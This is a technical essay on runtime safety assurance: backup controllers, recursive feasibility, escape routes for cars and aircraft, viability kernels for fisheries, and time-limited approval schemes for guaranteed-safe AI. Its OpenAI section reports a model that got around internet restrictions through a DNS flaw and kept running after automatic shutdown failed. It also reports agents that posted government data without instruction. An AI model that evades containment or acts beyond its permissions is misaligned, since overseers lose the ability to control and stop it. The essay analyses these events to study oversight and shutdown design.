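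### The safety theorem and the end state

Mehmood and colleagues call a command sequence permanently safe if the system meets every constraint while running it and then repeating its last command forever, under any disturbances in their stated set. They prove that the system meets its constraints at every step, whatever the two controllers propose, if it starts with a permanently safe sequence stored and the switch accepts only permanently safe sequences.

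The proof is by induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe from the current state, then the rest of it is permanently safe from the next state, and the switch replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The rest of the sequence is the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility, but here the switch stores it and runs it when necessary.

For a given command u, let T be the set of states from which repeating u forever breaks no constraint. Applying u in T leads to another state in T, so T is control-invariant, and it is robustly control-invariant if the definition covers every disturbance. Every accepted sequence ends in a set of this kind, which serves as the terminal set. For the car, u is 0 and T contains the parked states. The sequence must end with 0 because repeating −2 would put the car into reverse, which its constraints forbid.

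The switch only needs to check that one particular end state lies in such a set, without calculating the whole set. It can also check long sequences, because simulating one given plan takes much less work than searching for the best one. The three-step planner that had to end every plan with the car parked could not handle a speed of 10, but the switch can easily check a seven-step sequence.

The theorem makes the safety proof depend on the switch and its model. The model must cover everything the real system can do, and the switch must receive the current state. The switch must also keep running when the other software fails, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the two controllers on separate hardware, so that an infinite loop or crash in that software cannot stop the switch.

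Disturbances are harder to handle because a stored list of commands cannot react to them, so errors can build up as they did under fixed inputs in the scalar system. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead stores a sequence of feedback rules, which respond to the measured state. The rules lead the system back to a known safe set, where a backup controller takes over permanently. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, this method requires the designer to know the safe set in advance.

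A switch that rejected every command would also satisfy the theorem, but it would keep a parked car from ever moving. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a permanently safe sequence available, the backup always finds such a sequence, and the switch always recognizes it. Few real backups and switches are that reliable, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

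### Tests on robots and aircraft

In the first test, simulated robots started on a circle of radius 10 and had to cross to the opposite side. The main and backup controllers both used MPC, and the experimenters cut short the optimization to produce unsafe plans. With 12 robots, the switch rejected the main controller's proposal 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 (the required minimum was 1.7). With seven robots and uncertainty in their positions or movements, each check took at most about 2 milliseconds, and the robots made a decision every 300 milliseconds.

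The end-state check in this test is incomplete. The switch required that the robots' straight paths after the last command not cross, but robots can pass too close without crossing paths. Suppose one robot is at (−5, 0) and moves right at speed 2, while another is at (0, 1) and moves up at speed 0.1. Their paths never cross, but the robots pass within about 1.25 of each other. The backup drove the robots outwards, which makes such a case less likely, but the theorem requires a check that rules it out, such as calculating each pair's closest approach.

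In the second test, simulated F-16 fighter aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre. The backup was a set of neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared these networks on their own with Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone (feet) | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex (feet) |
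|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made large detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together because it intervened only when the 1,500-foot limit required it.

Here a plan had to end with every aircraft banked at less than 15 degrees and every pair moving apart for several seconds. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the square of the distance between them is an upward-opening quadratic function of time, so once they start to separate they never get closer again. But an aircraft banked at 15 degrees is still turning, so this argument holds only once both aircraft have levelled out.

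On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions. A real system would need much faster or parallel computation, as well as a check that allows for wind.

### Deadlines for recovery

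A switch can also intervene too early. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied a simulated spacecraft whose controller learns to compensate for faulty actuators. The controller recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of faults that changed its strength, within the range it had trained on. But recovery takes time, and a shield that latches (stays on once triggered) could put the spacecraft into a safe hold and suppress a controller that was able to recover.

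Shojaei's solution was a recovery deadline based on split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past observations to set a limit for the next one. Engineers measure recovery times in n test runs that they did not use for training. They sort the times and take the k-th shortest as the deadline, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 test runs and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. If the next run is exchangeable with the test runs, meaning every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its recovery time is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The controller therefore recovers by the deadline with probability at least 1 − α.

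With the deadline and a shield that accounted for the controller's adaptation, the controller stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught failures to recover. But such a deadline only indicates when a recovery has taken suspiciously long, not whether the backup will still work at that point. A car at 30 metres and speed 10 cannot wait one step for its main controller to recover, even if the controller reliably recovers in two. A safe deadline must also come before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover.

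The probability also applies only to faults like those in the test runs. For faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller recovered in 57% to 67% of cases, so a deadline based on familiar faults would be a poor guide for unfamiliar ones.

*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the deadline a hard requirement. The main controller may operate in one region, which lies inside a larger safe region. The backup must return the system from any state in the larger region to the main controller's region within a fixed time, without leaving the larger region. This guarantee covers every permitted starting state instead of 95% of them, but the designer needs a model of the dynamics to prove it.

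*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) also bases its safety proof on the recovery mode. The everyday controller may do anything that keeps a certified switch to recovery available, so only the recovery mode needs an accurate model. The everyday controller needs no invariant set of its own, which suits robots working at the limits of their performance. The guarantee lasts only while such a switch is available, so the system must still trigger it in time.

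### Aircraft that end every plan in a circle

An aeroplane cannot use stopping as its backup plan because it has to keep moving to stay in the air. A car that could never go slower than 2 had no safe states on a road that ended in a wall, but an aeroplane can turn. *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees*, by Schouwenaars, How and Feron, required every plan to end in a circle that the aircraft could fly indefinitely without hitting an obstacle. The terminal set contains a repeated motion instead of a resting point, so the shifted plan ends with one more step around the circle.

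The simulated aircraft was small, flew at 2 to 4 metres per second, turned at up to 30 degrees per second and could see obstacles within 30 metres. At full speed, its tightest circle has a radius of about 7.6 metres. The planner planned six seconds ahead. It optimized the first three seconds and used the other three only to check that the aircraft could reach a circle, to its left or right, that lay entirely within the area it could see.

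| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear corridor, no circle required | reached the goal in 28 seconds |
| Blocked corridor, no circle required | no feasible plan after 17 seconds, followed by a crash |
| Blocked corridor, circle required | took another route and reached the goal in 33 seconds |
| Wider dead end, circle required | entered the dead end and circled there safely |

In the last case the aircraft stayed safe but did not complete its mission, as the feasibility theorem allows.

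To keep the calculations simple, the planner checks eight points on each circle. A circle can cut the corner of an obstacle between two of these points, so Schouwenaars and colleagues enlarge every obstacle by a margin, which their formula puts at about 2.5 metres for a circle of this size. They also make the circle's radius proportional to speed, although the tightest possible radius grows with the square of the speed. At 2 metres per second, the planned circle is therefore twice as wide as necessary, which reduces performance somewhat but doesn't affect safety.

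Schouwenaars's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Safe trajectory planning of autonomous vehicles*, reports a test of the method on an unmanned Boeing aircraft. The thesis also extends the method to several vehicles that plan in turn, each accounting for the others' latest plans and holding patterns.

Circling counts as safe forever only if the model's state leaves out fuel. If the state includes fuel, the circle is no longer invariant, because each lap burns some. Every plan would then have to end with a landing, so the aircraft would always need a runway within reach. The same applies to a hovering helicopter and to the F-16s, which began their test with a stored plan to circle forever.

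### Cars that always have a checked escape

On the road, other drivers are the main disturbance. In Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, a car's ordinary planner chooses a route based on what other road users will probably do. A verifier then calculates everywhere each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules. It finds the last moment on the chosen route when the car could still escape, and adds an escape route from there in which the car brakes or swerves.

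The car may drive only this verified combination. If the verifier cannot approve a new combination in time, the car continues along the previous one, including its escape route. The car starts from a standstill, which is the base case of the induction.

The escape route must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car can be standing still in a suitable place, or it can be following another vehicle at a safe distance. If the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car, the safe distance is

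v²/2a − v_f²/2a_f + vδ,

where v is the car's speed, a its maximum deceleration and δ its reaction time, and v_f and a_f are the speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle in front. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a car with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs 9 metres. If the vehicle in front is doing only 20, the car needs about 40.

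*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a car in which a language model makes the driving decisions. On a motorway, the backup plan can end with a verified adaptive cruise control taking over, so the car does not need to stop in traffic.

The escape route also determines how far ahead the verifier must check. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) sets the horizon to the time the car needs to reach a safe state. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer. In that extra time other vehicles could reach more of the road, so the verifier rejects more plans. The tests used a compromise of 4 metres per second squared, at which a car going 20 metres per second stops in five seconds and 50 metres.

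Pek and Althoff tested their method on a BMW, sometimes with random steering and acceleration as the chosen route. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, tested it on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car drove only safe routes even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that the verifier can keep a car safe despite a bad planner, but weaker evidence about accident rates, because recorded drivers cannot react to the car.

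Pek and colleagues call their guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. For example, the verifier ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane because the law requires them to keep their distance. Pek and Althoff argue that if someone runs into the car anyway, its operator can prove that the other driver broke the rules.

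Robots also use stopping as a backup. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) treats a robot arm's state as safe if full braking would stop the arm before its parts hit each other, and trains a neural network to recognize such states. *Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies a robot's motion together with an emergency brake, but only for a declared period. After that, the stopped robot stays safe only if nothing can run into it.

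### When the obstacle keeps coming

Suppose the car faces an obstacle that moves 1 metre towards it in every step, so that d⁺ = d − v − 1. The car cannot reverse, so if it parks 10 metres away, it breaks the constraint d ≥ 0 at step 11. No gap is large enough, so the viability kernel is empty, as it was for the parked car that slid on ice.

A collision is inevitable from every state of the car, even parked a kilometre away, by the definition in *Inevitable collision states*, which covers both moving and fixed obstacles. No finite check can detect this, because a k-step check accepts any car parked at least k metres away. If the car had a reverse gear and an endless clear road behind it, it could stay safe by backing away at 2 metres per step.

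Similarly, *Motion Safety with People* concludes that nobody can guarantee that a robot among people will never be in a collision. Designers can try to minimize the risk, or they can guarantee something weaker. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi guarantee passive motion safety, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest.

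For the car, this means replacing d ≥ 0 with a constraint that a parked car satisfies at any gap and a moving car satisfies only if d ≥ v + 1, so that it cannot hit the obstacle during the coming step. The parked states are then control-invariant whatever the obstacle does, so they can serve as the terminal set, and the proof of recursive feasibility works unchanged.

While the car brakes, it loses 1 metre of room per step to the approaching obstacle, the same amount it lost to the ice, so the required gap is again v(v + 4)/4, or 35 metres at speed 10. The table shows full braking from gaps of 40 and 34 metres.

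| Step | Speed | Gap, starting from 40 | Gap, starting from 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 34 |
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 23 |
| 2 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | |

Both cars collide with the obstacle. The car that started at 40 metres satisfies the guarantee because it has been standing still for six steps when the collision happens. The car that started at 34 metres does not satisfy it because it is still moving when it hits the obstacle during the fifth step.

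*SafeGuardPF* (2016) uses a continuous-time condition with the same structure, taken from a formally verified robot controller. The condition adds the robot's stopping distance, v²/2b, to Vv/b, the distance that an obstacle with speed V covers while the robot brakes at rate b. Another term covers the robot's reaction time, during which it might still be accelerating.

Passive safety limits the harm that the robot's own motion can do, but a lorry that drives into a parked robot can still destroy it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that no collisions would happen if every moving robot and obstacle followed the same rule. However, a robot's designer cannot make other people adopt it.

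Legal safety weakens the proof by leaving drivers who break the rules out of the set of disturbances, while passive safety weakens it by adding some collisions to the set of permitted states. If a driver breaks the rules and runs into a parked car, neither guarantee has failed.

Passive safety also assumes that stopping is harmless. A robot that stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire exit satisfies the constraint, because the constraint depends only on the gap and the speed, not on where the robot stops. The designer must add constraints that rule out stopping in such places, which shrinks the terminal set to places where the robot may safely remain.

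## Deploying an AI system for a limited time with a safe mode

A car can end a plan safely by parking, and an aircraft by circling, but an AI system that writes software or manages a supply chain has no standard equivalent. One proposal for guaranteed-safe AI is to approve such a system for a limited period, then switch it off or restrict it unless a verifier approves the next period. Repeated approvals can guarantee safety indefinitely only if the operator can always switch the system off in time and everything stays safe afterwards.

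### Approving one period at a time

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a deployment option in which the operator runs the system for a finite horizon. If the verifier has not approved it for redeployment by the end, the system shuts down or enters a safe mode. A shorter horizon gives the verifier less to check and should make its guarantee more reliable. While the system runs, a monitor compares observations with the world model, and the operator can disable the system if the two disagree.

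The scheme has the same structure as recursive feasibility. An approved period corresponds to a plan, the safe mode to the terminal set, and a renewal to replacing one plan with the next. A renewal can fail without causing harm, because the system then finishes its current plan, which ends in the safe mode. Each approval must therefore cover the shutdown and what follows it. An approval that covers only 24 hours of operation has the same flaw as the three-step check that passed the car at 25 metres.

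Conditions 4 to 6 apply directly here. There must be a safe mode that breaks no constraint, someone must know how to keep the system in it, and the system must be able to reach it before the current approval runs out.

### The dispute over short horizons

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* criticized guaranteed-safe AI, partly on the grounds that any guarantees would hold at best "over short periods of time". Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on guaranteed-safe AI, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

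Ammann accepts that nobody yet knows how long a horizon verifiers can handle, but argues that even short horizons could be very useful. In a design like Black-Box Simplex, the verifier only has to prove that the backup controller could still recover the system over at least the next two steps.

This answers the objection for the main controller, but it moves the long-horizon problem to the backup. From 50 metres at speed 10, the car can hold its speed for two steps and still have the 30 metres it needs to stop. The verifier checks only two steps ahead, but it relies on someone having already worked out that the car needs five more steps and 30 metres to brake. For an electricity grid, someone would have to find the corresponding region, or simulate the backup until the grid settled. Dickson's objection therefore has little force where the backup is simple and well understood, but still applies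 where the backup's behaviour is hard to predict.

Ammann similarly limits the claim, saying the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and other fields with a solid scientific basis. It works poorly for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticized the agenda in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible, or that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A sound overapproximation is vacuous if it allows so much that the verifier can never approve anything useful. This objection is more serious than Dickson's because recoverability depends on the same model. If the model allows people to react to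 a shutdown in almost any way, no backup will pass the check.

Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the work is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann's list of suitable domains does not fully answer this. Ammann argues that narrow applications, such as secure software and infrastructure, would make society more resilient to dangerous AI elsewhere. That may be right, but it would not provide a guarantee about the dangerous AI itself.

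His claim that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless is less convincing. Every such guarantee depends on a world model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. But it has to do so while the backup can still recover the system.

### Working out a renewal schedule

Suppose each approval lasts 24 hours, the verifier takes 6 hours to reach a decision, and the system takes 2 hours to stop safely. Verification must then start by hour 16, so that if it fails, the operator learns this by hour 22 and can stop the system by hour 24. If verification started at hour 17, the operator would not learn of a failure until hour 23, and the last hour of the shutdown would fall outside the approved period.

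Verification must start no later than the horizon minus the time needed to verify and stop. An operator who wants time for a second attempt, in case the verifier crashes or its result is inconclusive, must start by hour 10. An operator who wants time for three attempts must start by hour 4, and there isn't enough time for four.

The verifier also works from old information. It measures the state at hour 16, but the system keeps running during the six hours of verification, so the proof must cover everything the system could do in that time. If the new approval covers 24 hours from the measurement, it expires at hour 40, only 18 hours after the verifier issues it. The next verification must start by hour 32, so the cycle repeats every 16 hours, and the verifier is busy for 6 of them.

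Ammann describes a trade-off in which shorter periods are easier to verify but require the next approval sooner. If verification time grows with the square of the horizon, for example, doubling the horizon quadruples the verification time.

| Horizon (hours) | Time to verify (hours) | Latest start (hour) | Verifiers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | none | |
| 6 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 24 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
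| 48 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| 72 | 54 | 16 | 4 |
| 96 | 96 | none | |

A two-hour horizon leaves no time for verification, because stopping the system takes the full two hours. With a 96-hour horizon, the approval would expire just as the verifier finished. The longer horizons between these two need several verifiers working in parallel, because each verification has to start before the previous one ends. If verification time grew exponentially with the horizon, approvals would become impossible at much shorter horizons.

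If AI cut the six-hour verification to a few minutes, it could start as late as almost hour 22 instead of hour 16, but the system would still need two hours to stop. Renewal also does not reset the risk that the world model is wrong, so the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound falls with each approval.

The schedule also assumes that the stopping time is known and stays the same.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

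A 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some evidence on how long it can take to stop an AI system. In September, a model in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model used a flaw in how the training environment handled DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

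That is a failure of condition 6. The system had a safe state, since a halted training run does no further harm, and the monitor raised the alarm in reasonable time. But the step that should have halted the run did not work. Any safety argument that relied on the network block had also failed when the model got around the block.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes layers of protection from training to public release, including training without live internet access.

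OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI states in *Control Room* (2026) that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output, and refuses the request if someone has marked the job for termination. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI aims to make the halt immediate.

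If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default. This is a good way to implement condition 5, because a stopped job stays stopped without anyone having to act. In effect, each job runs on a very short approval that it must keep renewing. But a renewal means only that nobody has ordered the job to stop, not that a verifier has found the next period safe.

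The 35 seconds also start only after a person or an automatic monitor decides to intervene. Under procedures OpenAI announced in August (Fortune, 2026), monitoring tools were to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff then had to pause the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass between detection and the order to stop, and the 35 seconds would add about 1%. Automatic stops can remove much of that delay if they work.

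Some behaviour will not trigger an alert. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. It then wrote new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. This was a renewal of sorts, but it relied on tests rather than a proof, and users had already encountered the failures before anyone knew to test for them.

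OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves closer to the guaranteed-safe proposal. In it, OpenAI argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

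These halts apply to research, which is the easiest work to stop because a pause in training delays OpenAI's own plans but does not interrupt a service such as hospital dispatch. OpenAI handles its public services separately, and the 35-second figure does not apply to them. That figure measures how soon a model stops producing output, which is only part of the time a safe shutdown takes.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

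Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that switching a system off can be dangerous, as it would be to disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. They conclude that a guaranteed-safe system needs a trustworthy backup, suited to its use, that can bring it to a safe state. That state is fairly easy to describe for a car, but harder for an AI agent that works through software, contracts and conversations, because the state at shutdown includes whatever the agent has already done.

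Suppose an agent approved to run for 24 hours publishes software at hour 10, and a thousand companies install it. Shutting the agent down at hour 24 does not remove the software, so a fault in it could still cause harm a year later. Similarly, if an agent orders medicines for delivery in six weeks and is then shut down, someone must still receive them, pay for them and cancel the orders that no longer make sense.

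A real case, on a much smaller scale, occurred in summer 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's agents found freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which nobody had instructed them to do. Nothing confidential leaked, but a switch that stops an agent in 35 seconds does not remove what the agent has already posted.

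Limiting how long an AI system is deployed reduces how much it can do, but not how long its effects last. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper addresses this in principle by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that are relevant to the safety specification. A 24-hour proof is therefore enough for a 24-hour deployment only if those effects also end within 24 hours. If the system publishes software, the proof must cover the software's whole working life.

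An operator can limit lasting effects by holding back anything irreversible until a separate check has approved it. Ammann describes a stricter method, meant to stop an AI system from hiding harmful content inside a valid answer. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit per question. At 100 questions a day, that is still up to 36,500 bits a year, however often the operator renews its approval. The method also doesn't prevent harm from a correct answer that the safety specification failed to rule out.

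### When people come to depend on the service

Shutting down an AI system may be safe when the system is first deployed but dangerous later, even if the system itself never changes. Suppose an ambulance service with 60 human dispatchers introduces an AI dispatcher. Without the AI, the service would need 40 human dispatchers. One leaves every month. Training a replacement takes six months, and the service trains nobody while the AI is running.

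| Month | Human dispatchers | Enough to take over tonight? | Enough to carry on indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | yes | yes |
| 15 | 45 | yes | yes, if training starts at once |
| 16 | 44 | yes | no |
| 20 | 40 | yes | no |
| 21 | 39 | no | no |

With 45 dispatchers, the service can switch off the AI and start training new dispatchers. Its staff falls to 40 after five months, and from the sixth month a new dispatcher replaces each one who leaves. With 44, the staff would fall to 39 before the first trainee is ready.

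A verifier that checks only whether at least 40 people could take over tonight would approve the system for five months too long. Having 40 dispatchers looks like a safe mode but is not a control-invariant set, just as a speed of 4 close to the wall was not. A verifier that still uses the original figure of 60 would approve the system forever. This violates condition 1, because the state omits a quantity that determines whether shutdown is safe.

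To fix this, the state must include the number of trained dispatchers, and each approval must require that the service end the period with at least 45, or with enough people already in training. The service could then keep the AI running indefinitely by training one person a month. It would have to pay for staff who have little to do on an ordinary day, an expense that organizations tend to cut. If nobody trains replacements, the rule will eventually require shutting down a system that has worked perfectly, and the operator will have a strong incentive to relax it.

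*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose their influence, without any AI system seizing power, and might not be able to regain it. The argument is conceptual and gives no date after which shutdown stops being safe. But in the societies it describes, unlike in the ambulance service, the people who would have to order a shutdown may lose the power to do so, or come to depend on the system too much to want to.

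If that is right, it may be safe to turn off one deployment but unsafe to turn them all off together. A hospital without dispatchers can borrow some from a neighbour, but not if every hospital has let its dispatchers go. A proof about a single AI system would not cover this unless the system's world model included what other organizations were doing.

*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan for the British programme, lists a closely related problem among its open challenges, which is whether institutions can adopt AI without losing the channels through which people now keep those institutions broadly aligned with human interests. The programme funds social scientists to work on such questions, but it has no formal condition for when dependence has gone too far.

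### From controllers to cybersecurity

The Safeguarded AI programme is the most substantial attempt so far to build guaranteed-safe AI. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, sets out a plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would ensure that an autonomous agent operates only within agreed limits. Researchers would train controllers with finite-horizon safety guarantees for particular domains. If verification of the main controller failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but worse performance would take over.

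Dalrymple also limited the domains in which to try this first. A domain had to be "known in principle", with a solid scientific understanding and good measurements, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small differences in the starting conditions would not make the forecast unreliable. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. These criteria favour systems that could meet conditions 1 to 3, so success there would provide little evidence about AI agents in open-ended settings.

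Each certificate that Dalrymple wanted would show that if a condition A holds at one time, then a condition B holds at a later time with a probability within stated limits. If B implies A, the same certificate can apply again from the later time, so renewal would require only a measurement to confirm that A still holds, instead of a new proof. The certificate must also cover the time in between if the system is to be safe throughout. A is then a kind of terminal set, and finding a suitable one is the hard part, as it was for the car.

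The plan changed before anyone had tested it at scale. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have many of the capabilities a dedicated machine-learning team was meant to develop. ARIA therefore stopped choosing a team for that work and moved its £18 million budget to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure.

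ARIA later dropped its planned funding call for applications in physical systems as well. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. These reasons don't imply that finite-horizon guarantees with a backup are technically impossible, but the programme gave up its main planned test of whether they work.

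The May 2026 thesis centres on tooling and starts with cybersecurity. Combining a main controller, a runtime monitor and a certified backup remains a possible later application, and the programme ends in late 2027. Software is a more promising place to start because its rules are written down, so a proof can cover every possible run. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can make software more secure, but it doesn't show whether an AI agent can stop safely after a day's work.

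The physical applications that ARIA had already funded continue to their scheduled end. One team works on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA, it has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and begun working with industrial partners. This work prepares for a safeguarded controller but does not demonstrate one.

In the second half of 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was still commissioning its main cybersecurity work. It invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate partner tried to break each system. According to *ARIA*, a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect, the programme offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and the next deadline for proposals was 31 October 2026.

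There appears to be no public demonstration of a general AI agent that works under a time-limited proof, renews it and falls back to a certified safe mode. The closest working examples are driving systems that keep a checked escape route, including SanDRA, which uses a language model as the driver. These systems renew their approvals every few moments and work because engineers could describe a safe final state in a few equations. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), expects AI to speed up the search for proofs, but writes that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

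## Fisheries, climate and economies: where such sets have been computed

Researchers have computed viability kernels, exactly or approximately, for simplified models of fisheries, the climate and the world economy. Much of this work uses viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed to study how a system can stay within limits indefinitely. The method is the same as for the car, but the equations for nature and society are much less accurate, and people have to choose the limits.

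### A fishery with a minimum catch

Let s be the size of a fish stock as a share of the largest stock its waters can support. Each year the stock grows by 0.4s(1 − s) and the fleet takes a catch h, so next year's stock is s⁺ = s + 0.4s(1 − s) − h. The local community needs a catch of at least 0.08 a year, and the stock must not fall below 0.2.

A smaller catch always leaves more fish, so a stock can stay within the limits forever exactly when it can do so with the minimum catch. Growth is at least 0.08 when s is between 0.276 and 0.724. A stock above 0.724 shrinks towards that level and stays safe, but a stock below 0.276 shrinks faster every year. The viability kernel is therefore s ≥ 0.276.

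The table shows a stock that starts at 0.25, with the minimum catch every year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.239 | 0.232 | 0.223 | 0.212 | 0.199 |

A starting stock of 0.25 passes a five-year check, but the stock breaks its limit in year six. If every plan had to end with a stock of at least 0.276, no plan from 0.25 would pass.

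If the community needs a catch of 0.11, the kernel is empty, because growth never exceeds 0.1. But a previously unfished stock could supply that catch for 36 years before falling below 0.2 in year 37, so three decades of good catches would not show that the fishery can last.

With a catch of 0.08, any minimum set on the stock up to 0.276 gives the same kernel, because a stock that starts below 0.276 keeps falling until no fish remain. This boundary depends on how much the community needs to catch and how fast the fish breed.

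### Fleets that cannot stop at once

Boat owners and employers of crews cannot cut their catch suddenly. Suppose the catch can fall by at most 0.02 a year until it reaches 0.08. The state must then include last year's catch, and the smallest safe stock depends on that catch.

| Last year's catch | Smallest safe stock |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.276 |
| 0.12 | 0.293 |
| 0.14 | 0.326 |
| 0.16 | 0.372 |

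Last year's catch matters here in the same way as the car's speed. A stock of 0.35 is safe after a catch of 0.14 but can no longer be saved after a catch of 0.16.

Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A Viability Analysis for a Bio-Economic Model*, studied a continuous-time fishery of this kind. Its two state variables are the stock x and the fishing effort e, which roughly measures the number of boats at work. The catch is qex, where q is a constant. The regulator controls how quickly effort changes, within fixed limits. The stock must stay above a minimum, effort must not exceed the fleet's capacity, and the fishery must never lose money:

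pqex − ce − C ≥ 0,

where p is the price of fish, c the cost of each unit of effort and C a fixed cost. The model has no disturbances.

If r is the stock's natural growth rate and l the largest stock the waters can support, the kernel is empty whenever r is below 4pq²Cl/(pql − c)². At that threshold, the most profitable steady level of fishing only just covers the fixed cost. If the stock grows faster and the fleet is small enough, the kernel contains every permitted state and the regulator does not need to act. Between these extremes, some permitted states lie outside the kernel. Béné and colleagues find the boundary by following the fastest possible cut in effort backwards in time from a state where the fishery can remain, just as full braking gave the car's boundary. On this curve the regulator has to cut effort as fast as possible, but well inside the kernel it can choose between policies.

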